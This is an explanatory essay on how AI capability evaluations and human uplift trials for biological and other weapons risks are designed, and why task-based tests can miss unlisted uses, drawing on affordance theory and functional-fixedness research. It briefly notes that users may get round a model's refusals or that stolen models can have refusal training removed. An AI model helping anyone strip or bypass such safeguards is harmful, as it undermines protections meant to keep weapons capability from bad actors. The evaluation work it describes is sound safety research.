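# Why task-based capability evaluations may miss novel strategies and unanticipated affordances

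## How AI capability evaluations are built

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The system today is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Testers give it a task, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure, and score its response. Developers have long used these tests to compare models and measure progress. Since about 2023, they have also used them to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Decisions about releasing a model, restricting it or guarding it against theft now depend partly on the scores.

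*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) describes capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems "can and cannot do". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) uses a separate test, the alignment evaluation, to measure a model's propensity to put its abilities to harmful use. A model may be able to write a persuasive lie but almost always decline to. A capability evaluation should still record the ability, because a user may find a way round the refusal, or a thief may copy the model and train the refusal away. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims go wrong.

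### From a list of harms to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the usual evaluation process into four steps. Testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks and, if it can, take some action such as withholding the model. In practice, someone must also set the threshold score that triggers this action.

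An invented village baking show can illustrate the steps without reference to weapons. Its committee worries that a chatbot will let a complete beginner beat bakers with thirty years' practice.

The committee starts with threat models, which describe who could cause which harm with an AI system, and by what steps. In one of its threat models, the beginner asks for a prize-winning recipe and follows it. In another, the beginner bakes badly all summer, sends the chatbot a photograph of every loaf and learns from its diagnoses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. It describes them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes alongside a model. The first threat model concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate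 science degree, who make a known weapon with the model's help. The second concerns a well-funded team that develops a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Scarce expertise is the bottleneck in this second threat model, meaning a step or resource that every route to the harm requires.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The committee cannot hold the show in advance, so it collects a hundred questions about faults in bread and adds a longer task, adapting a recipe to weak flour and a cold kitchen. People who test models for weapons risks use proxies because nobody can responsibly make a pathogen to find out whether a model helps. One of Anthropic's proxies is a defensive task. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16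 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus, and independent specialists graded the plans. A task like this is meant to draw on much the same skills as an attack would, while producing a plan to keep crops healthy.

Proxy tasks differ in format. In a question set, testers mark the model's answers to fixed questions against a key. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and testers score the outcome. In a human uplift trial, testers compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use. The difference in their success is the uplift. Sources differ on whether uplift trials count as capability evaluations. Carro and colleagues exclude studies of AI's effect on human subjects, while Barnett and Thiergart include uplift studies. Anthropic reports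 question sets, agent tasks and work with human participants together.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, surrounding software or further training. The baking committee lets the chatbot look at photographs, search the web and try each question several times, because a determined contestant would do the same. Anthropic ran much of its biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may need this kind of advantage over the public to rule out misuse. Testers would have a model without safety training and the freedom to train it further,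 while ordinary users could reach the model only through a monitored service.

Evaluators need a reference point to interpret a score. One option is the average score of experts who answer the same questions. Anthropic used an expert average for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. For two longer tasks, in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

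Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold has no numerical cutoff, so somebody has to judge whether a score of 0.87 on a virology task amounts to significant help. Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does.

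The last step is to act. The show committee opens a separate class for entries made with a chatbot's help. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied filters that screen requests in real time, limits on who can be exempted from those filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the general arrangement an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a "tripwire".

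Developers also want some warning before a dangerous model exists, so they test current models for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find one. This works only if the precursor does appear first and the interval before the dangerous ability is long enough for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting the length of that interval, or even for showing that there will be one.

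### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of its September 2026 models in-house. This makes sense because, as Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023, a developer's own researchers know how the model works and can access parts of it that outsiders cannot. Shevlane and colleagues also called for independent auditors, and described the supply as underdeveloped.

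METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is one of several independent evaluators. Its two assessments of Anthropic models in September 2026 provided a real but fairly limited outside check. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Its main concern was whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies. For Mythos 5.1, assessed earlier that month, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR did both assessments unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit each summary before METR approved the final text.

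Governments also test models. In 2023 the United States and Britain each founded an institute to do this, and in August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation.

Developers decide how to respond to evaluation results using safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance which abilities call for which protections. According to Karnofsky, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks by December 2024. Google DeepMind's biological threshold at that time was a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means. All three companies had based their thresholds on particular harms that somebody could describe.

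Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, still has such lines, but it ties them less firmly to particular tests and promises. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead of fixed tests, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. An evaluation result is then one piece of evidence in an argument written mostly by the developer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),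 welcomes the risk reports that the policy requires because they make the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

For customers, the most visible result is that one model can become two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. Legal duties now affect testing too. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks.

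### What a pass shows, and what a failure shows

A model passes one of these tests by succeeding at the task, so in this field a pass is bad news. A pass is also firmer evidence than a failure. A model that has once designed a working recipe for weak flour can design one, even if it fails on later attempts. Testers still have to make sure that the model had not seen the answers beforehand and that the marking was sound. Doubts about marking are one reason Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The automatic marking may accept designs that would never yield a functioning virus.

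A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. The same DNA test may also reject designs that would work. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the company is not confident that differences on this test correspond to differences in real-world success. A model may also refuse the task, or the testers may prompt it in the wrong way. Shevlane and colleagues recall that the language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. The model had not changed, so any earlier failure that this prompt would have prevented was a case of under-elicitation, meaning a low result on a listed task because the testers did not draw out the ability.

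Failing a task is some evidence that a model can't do a dangerous one, if the dangerous task requires the same ability. A chatbot that cannot explain why a loaf has sunk is unlikely to coach a beginner to win a bread competition. Karnofsky builds on this with the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Cheaper tests are useful to the extent that they measure something the limit eval requires, because a model that fails them should then fail the limit eval too.

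He also expected easy tests to stop being reassuring as models improved, and that has happened. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without building more hard tasks. This problem affects how Anthropic applies its two biological thresholds. For known weapons, the company acts on tests that the model passed. For new weapons, where the harm could be greater, it bases its judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short on the model's few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. Despite this judgement, which it holds with some uncertainty, Anthropic restricted access to the relevant biology.

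Evaluators choose a prerequisite task because it is necessary for the routes to harm they have in mind, but a model might not need it for other routes. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if there were an unanticipated path to the same harm, a model's failure at the task would be only weak evidence of safety. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown threat models among the limits of evaluation, and expect the problem to be worst with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies.

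Testers of AI models work from a list that people drew up in advance, so they may miss an important capability that isn't on it. Suppose a baking committee's chatbot fails every question about bread, even under the best elicitation anyone can devise, and the committee relaxes. A beginner then gives the chatbot twenty years of published results and learns that the class for rye biscuits has had a single entrant in most years and none in the last three. The beginner enters mediocre rye biscuits and wins first prize. Better prompting or harder bread questions would not have exposed this, because the ability that mattered was reading old results, and the committee had no task for it.

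## What an uplift figure measures and leaves out

The baking committee could also have run an uplift trial by giving the chatbot to half of a group of beginners and counting how many in each half baked a loaf good enough to win the bread class. Uplift is the success rate of people with the model minus the success rate of people without it, for a specific task and group. A figure from undergraduates writing a plan may not hold for trained virologists, or for carrying out the plan.

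*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, focuses on harmful tasks and the bad actors who might attempt them. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, which need not involve people.

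### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the success rate with it. Researchers report the change in three ways:

- The difference is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points.
- The ratio is p₁ / p₀.
- The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

The same result can look quite different depending on the measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked beginners to keep cells alive in a laboratory. Among those with language models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet. That is a difference of 13.5 percentage points, a ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 1.8.

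Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly right only if very few people in the internet group had succeeded. If 10% of them had, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34% with the models, which is 3.4 times as high. If 50% had, it would mean a success rate of 82%, which is about 1.6 times as high.

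The ratio has no finite value when nobody succeeds without the model, because it requires dividing by zero. It therefore can't distinguish a rise from 0% to 1% from a rise from 0% to 90%. The odds ratio has the same problem, but the difference still works, giving 1 and 90 percentage points. A small study can also record a zero by chance. If none of 25 people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

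### A route that nobody measured

Suppose the committee runs its trial and finds that the chatbot raises a beginner's chance of winning the bread class from 5% to 6%. The chatbot also raises the chance of winning the neglected rye biscuit class from 0% to 10%, but the committee has not thought of this. A beginner enters both classes, and winning one does not change the chance of winning the other.

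| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread class (measured) | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 1.2 |
| Rye biscuits (not measured) | 0% | 10% | 10 points | undefined |
| At least one prize | 5% | 15.4% | 10.4 points | 3.1 |

The last row comes from multiplying the chances of losing each class. With the chatbot, the beginner loses both classes with probability 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846, which leaves a 15.4% chance of at least one prize. Without it, the probability is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance. The study's reported uplift of one percentage point is correct for bread, but the chatbot roughly triples the beginner's chance of winning at least one prize.

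The result does not depend much on whether winning at bread and winning at biscuits are independent. The combined chance is 10% if everyone who wins at bread also wins at biscuits, and 16% if nobody wins both. A beginner with time for only one entry would choose biscuits and have a 10% chance. In all these cases the true rise is at least five percentage points.

Recruiting more beginners would only have given the committee a more precise estimate of the one-point rise in the bread class. If the committee had counted any prize at the show and let people enter whatever they liked, the total would have included the biscuit wins, even though nobody had predicted them. An uplift trial can therefore pick up an unlisted use if the outcome is broad enough to include it and the participants have the freedom and time to find it.

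### What recent trials found

Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy compared with the internet alone, and the gain could have been due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

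In a trial run between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks, which was 5.2% with models (4 of 77) and 6.6% without (5 of 76). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

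So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Trials with written tasks have found larger effects. UK AISI's figure of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) comes from written protocols, so, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, it is evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing anything with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with models were 4.16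 times as accurate as those without.

A larger trial followed in July 2026. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. They had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if some measure improved by at least 10% of its range, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all these conditions. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model,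 which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Whether participants could have found another use

Hong and colleagues fixed the goals of their tasks but left the methods open. They supplied no protocols, made participants choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and allowed unlimited attempts. If a participant had grown healthier cells by using a model in an unforeseen way, the success rate would have gone up. But the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately, so a participant who found a way to avoid a step altogether would have received no credit for it.

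The other trials were narrower. Zhang and colleagues let people switch between models and combine their answers, but chose the problems for them. UK AISI asked all its participants to write a protocol for the same purpose. Gupta and colleagues gave participants the least choice. They specified the weapon, the target, the budget and the attacker's background so that experts could compare the plans directly. Experts graded each stage and also estimated the whole plan's chance of success, so an unusual plan could still have scored well, but participants could not improve a plan by choosing a different weapon or target.

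People also need time to learn what a model is good for. Participants in the Hong trial had four hours of general training beforehand and then up to eight weeks of practice, though only during sessions. Yet 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out why an experiment was failing. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task, but in UK AISI's laboratory studies, those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed.

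In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten participants worked on the problems over two months, while the other 47 typically did one task each. Models working alone often scored higher than people using models, so many participants were probably not using the models as effectively as they could. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant one day with the model and tried to balance the groups by prior experience with language models. UK AISI gives no training time alongside its figure of 4.7. One of the Hong trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), adds that outsiders may need months to develop tools and techniques that make a model more useful. A trial of a new model usually ends before outsiders have developed these.

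If a participant did find a new use, it might barely affect the result. If only one of the 77 people with model access in the Hong trial had discovered a trick that made success certain, the completion rate would have risen by at most 1.3 percentage points, which the researchers could not have distinguished from chance. Outside a trial, that person could teach the trick to thousands of others. Hong and colleagues would have been most likely to notice it in the chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks they kept.

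Someone still has to read those records with the right question in mind. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-examination of them by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It was published in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set before starting the practical work. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people with models as choosing correctly, but this included people who asked for the right items along with several wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original coding.

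Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models held people back, as did a lack of manual skill. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so repeating the trial could show more uplift. The original coding was wrong about a step the researchers had deliberately chosen to track, and they would have been even less likely to notice a use they were not tracking.

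The other trials would have had similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues classified 28 kinds of behaviour in participants' written responses, but the categories they name, such as deference and independence, describe how people dealt with the model, not what new uses they found for it. In UK AISI's study, someone who spent the time on a different use they had found for the model would probably have counted as failing to write a feasible protocol. An expert grading plans for Gupta and colleagues might have noticed an original idea but would have had no separate score for it.

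### The case for testing people

Uplift trials are still the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. They compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the results can contradict both test scores and expert opinion. By early 2025, a leading model was outperforming most virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models in the Hong trial would complete the central tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were far lower, and the expected gap did not appear.

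More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Without that group for comparison, they might have credited the models with successes that people could have achieved using only the internet.

The article for METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. It recommends running such trials about every six months, because a thorough one takes too long to fit between finishing a model and releasing it. It acknowledges that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a beginner doing laboratory work. A trial of expert teams designing something new would be much harder to run, partly because researchers would have to decide what counted as success.

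In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose making human-centred trials a standard part of safety testing. These trials would have at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The main measure is the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. A second ratio divides HAI by H or the model's score alone, whichever is higher. If this second ratio is below one, people with the model did worse than the better of the two did alone, as often happened in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

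The proposal also addresses weaknesses in existing trials. Researchers would vary how much training participants receive, what software surrounds the model and how long people have to adapt to it. They would also check whether results on a safe proxy task predict results on similar tasks. Between trials, developers would use a new model version's benchmark scores to estimate its uplift, and run another human trial if the estimate crossed a threshold.

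Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They warn that strict statistical corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish uncorrected results as well. Gupta and colleagues used such a correction. They also required uplift in both new and revised plans, although in at least one field the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Their rule is good at preventing false alarms, but it could miss a real improvement that occurs in only one kind of plan.

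The proposal also calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. RAND's trial had only 15 teams, and OpenAI's had 25 people in each condition. The Hong trial looks more reassuring by this standard than its low completion rates suggest, because its results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase on the tasks it measured. But a fivefold threshold may be too high. The beginner's chance of a prize at the baking show rises only about threefold, from 5% to 15.4%, and would be well below that threshold even if the committee had measured every class.

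An uplift ratio also does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Hong trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

When H is zero, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. This is sensible because a model that makes an impossible task possible deserves attention even if few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to study whether AI helps by suggesting approaches a person would not have considered. But their trials still start from a task somebody has chosen. The baking committee would see the flag only if it ran a trial on rye biscuits, or counted them in a broader outcome whose baseline was also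 zero.

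## What an affordance is and whether all of them can be listed

The baking committee overlooked the rye biscuits because nobody on it had considered that a chatbot could use old show results to win a prize. Psychologists and designers call such possibilities affordances. AI evaluators have borrowed the word, but its meaning has shifted.

### Four senses of the word

The American psychologist Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. He coined the noun because no existing term referred to an animal and its surroundings together. A level, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but an adult's knee height is too high for a small child. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object, so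 measuring the object alone is not enough to find them.

Gibson noted that one object can have many affordances. A throwable stone can also be a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob. He also allowed for affordances that no creature has used. He described an ecological niche as a set of affordances, and thought some niches might still be empty.

Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, described losing patience with an online discussion in which designers wrote things like "I put an affordance there". He was partly to blame, because his 1988 book on the design of everyday things had brought the word into design with a narrower meaning than Gibson's, covering only the actions that a user can readily perceive. In a room with an armchair and a softball, a person could throw the chair and sit on the ball, so both actions are affordances in Gibson's sense. The narrower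 sense includes only sitting on the chair and throwing the ball.

Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, distinguished what is possible from what people can perceive. A pit covered by brush has a hidden affordance, because people can fall into it but can't see that. A handle on a locked door creates a false affordance, because the door looks as if it can be pulled open but can't. Evaluators can likewise miss a use that exists, or spend months guarding against one that would never work.

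Some affordances appear only after a person has acted on an earlier one. Someone who grasps a door handle can feel that it turns, and turning it puts the hand in position to pull. A tester who asks a model one question and marks the answer could miss uses that emerge at the third or fourth step. Gaver also warned that designers who work mainly from users' current needs and tasks "can overlook potential innovations suggested by new technologies". Evaluators who work from a list of known threats may likewise overlook new harms.

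Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, apply the word to the AI system itself. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A system's "available affordances" are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as access to the internet. They use this idea to distinguish three kinds of capability:

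- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of resources.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the resources it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present resources to obtain others.

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model like GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it has a web browser, it can find an online calculator, so the addition is within its reachable capabilities. They recommend an audit whenever a developer plans to expand a system's available affordances, because the system can become more dangerous without any change to the model. No set of tests could completely measure what they call absolute capabilities, because the definition covers every hypothetical set of resources and a tester can only try the sets that somebody has thought of.

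Internet access is an affordance in the auditing sense, while affordances in Gibson's sense are what that access makes possible, such as finding a calculator, ordering yeast or writing to a judge. A developer can list all the tools it has connected to a model, but listing everything the model could do with them is much harder. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, advise considering "every action that an affordance could enable". Nobody could follow this advice literally. But they also advise asking whether the system needs the resource at all and giving it only the permissions its task requires, which a developer can do without a complete list of actions.

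Here, an affordance is an action that an environment, object or tool makes possible for a given agent, whether or not anyone has noticed it. This is close to Gibson's sense, but the agent can be a person using a model or the model itself.

The rye biscuits example shows how an affordance differs from a capability, a strategy and an intention. The chatbot's capability is finding patterns in long tables. Combined with twenty years of published results, that capability gives the beginner an affordance, a way to find a class with no competition. The beginner's strategy is to enter that class, and the intention is to win a prize. If the committee burned the old results, the chatbot would keep its capability but the beginner would lose the affordance. A local historian with the same chatbot and results would have the same affordance, but might only want to know when people stopped making rye biscuits.

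### Why people overlook uses

In 1945 the psychologist Karl Duncker described an experiment in which he gave people a candle, a box of drawing pins and some matches. He asked them to attach the candle to a wall so that it would not drip on the table below. People tried to pin the candle to the wall or stick it there with melted wax. Very few thought of pinning the box to the wall and standing the candle in it. Duncker attributed this to functional fixedness, a mental block against using an object in a new way. When Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, people given an empty box were twice as likely to solve the problem as those given a box full of pins.

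Recent experience with an object can produce the same block. In 1951 Birch and Rabinowitz asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it, and the only heavy objects in the room were an electrical switch and a relay. Everyone who had just built a circuit with the relay used the switch as the weight, and most of those who had built one with the switch used the relay. When the researchers asked why, people said the object they chose was obviously better for the job.

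An evaluator who has spent months testing a model as a laboratory adviser may similarly find it hard to see other uses for it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved people testing AI. But functional fixedness does not seem to be limited to industrial societies. Researchers found signs of it among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who had used few manufactured tools.

Examples can cause fixation too. In one set of experiments, students with no experience of design tasks tended to fixate on a flawed sample design they were shown, such as one for a spill-proof coffee cup. The effect was weaker when the instructions also told them which features to avoid. A list of threat models might have the same effect on its readers, making the listed threats easier to think about and others harder.

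In 2012, McCaffrey tested a remedy by teaching people to break an object into parts and redescribe each part until the description no longer implied a use. A candle's wick, for example, becomes a string, and then interwoven fibrous strands. People who learned the technique solved 67% more problems of this kind than a control group. The baking committee could have redescribed its "baking adviser" as something that reads a great deal of text and reports patterns in it, and someone might then have thought of the old results. The technique helps people find more uses, but it gives them no way to know whether they have found them all.

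### The screwdriver argument

A more imaginative committee might overcome functional fixedness, but Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, claim that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend this claim to the limits of AI. One of their examples is a screwdriver, which can tighten screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. Another is an engine block, which can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles or crack coconuts.

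Their argument has six steps:

1. The uses of an object depend on the user's goals, abilities and surroundings as well as on the object.
2. These keep changing, and new uses create further uses. The number of uses is therefore "indefinite", which they distinguish from both finite and infinite.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that it can crack a coconut.
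4. Nobody can therefore list all the uses in advance.
5. An algorithm works by deduction from categories that somebody has fixed beforehand, so it can only recombine what those categories already contain.
6. An algorithm therefore cannot find or exploit a truly new affordance, and AI built on algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence.

The first four steps are enough to trouble an evaluator. The last two would limit what an AI system could discover by itself, but they would not limit a person using the system, such as the beginner with the rye biscuits.

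### Whether a complete list is possible

The first step is Gibson's point about seats and ponds, which is hard to dispute. It also means that an evaluator can't assume a list of a model's uses for one group of people holds for another.

Kauffman and Roli illustrate the second step with an imaginary colony of robots that mine a distant planet. One robot slides into a sharp piece of obsidian, which the colony needs, and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit other pieces of obsidian, so the robot can now detect them. A manufacturing error gives another robot a bump that fits the dent. This robot can now use its bump to recognise the first robot and follow it to the obsidian, a use that nobody could have listed before there were any dents.

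This argument is convincing for a whole economy over many years, but less so for a fixed system over a short period. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length can produce only a finite number of different answers, although there are far too many to read. The uses of those answers are still open-ended, because people can combine them with anything else in the world.

Kauffman and Roli go further and claim that set theory cannot apply to affordances, because nobody can establish that a given use will never be a use of some other object. Their conclusion does not follow, because mathematicians often reason about sets whose members nobody can fully identify. The set of computer programs that eventually stop is well defined, although no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to the set. Kauffman and Roli also point out that future uses do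 not have names yet. That is a good reason to think nobody can write the list today, but it does not show that the uses at a given time, for a given user, fail to form a set. Evaluators do not need to settle this dispute, because their problem is writing the list.

The third step is true but weaker than it looks, because a use that may not follow from another use can still follow from an object's properties and some general knowledge. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if it were told that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. The tractor is another example. Its inventors are said to have broken several chassis under a massive engine block before one of them noticed that the block was rigid enough to be the chassis.

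In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a large list of uses in this way. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 divide 3,816 household objects into parts, describe each part's shape, material and condition, and derive what someone could do with it. This produced 157,427 affordances, about 41 per object. Some depend on the object's condition. For example, a vacuum bag can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full. The list is certainly incomplete, but far longer than one a small committee would write.

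The fourth step therefore holds in practice, and evaluators should not expect to finish their lists. Searching is still useful, because an evaluator who finds one harmful use can act on it even if others remain. Programmers likewise find and fix many flaws in a large program, though they cannot list them all. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out further uses by completing a list, but they give no reason to think that those uses are numerous or dangerous.

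Evaluators also need to find only the harmful uses, not every use. An airline that bans screwdrivers from the cabin doesn't need to know that they can also scrape putty off windows. Similarly, evaluators can rule out most uses by starting from a serious harm and working backwards to what could cause it. But harmful uses can be hard to tell from harmless ones. Reading old baking results, for example, looks like harmless research, and usually is. And while an airline can do without screwdrivers, a developer that withheld a general-purpose model would lose all its good uses too. The developer therefore has to recognise the harmful uses if it wants to block only those.

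### Whether algorithms can find new uses

Some AI systems can already pick out unusual uses, which is evidence against the last two steps. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) gave 100 people and several language models 20 problems in which the usual tool was missing and they had to pick a substitute from four objects, such as a saucepan to hammer in a nail. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and they included objects that people associate with the missing tool but that would not work. People chose correctly about 86% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85% when the prompt told it to assess each object separately before choosing. Without that instruction, it scored about 12 percentage points lower than people. The older GPT-3.5 did far worse.

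Models did worse on a harder test by Qian and colleagues, who turned their list into about 14,000 tasks. In each task, a model had to choose an object and the part of it that would solve a problem. Ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but got both the object and the part right only 19% of the time. Rare uses were harder than common ones, and more step-by-step reasoning helped little. GPT-5.2 scored 18%, while Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, scored 26%.

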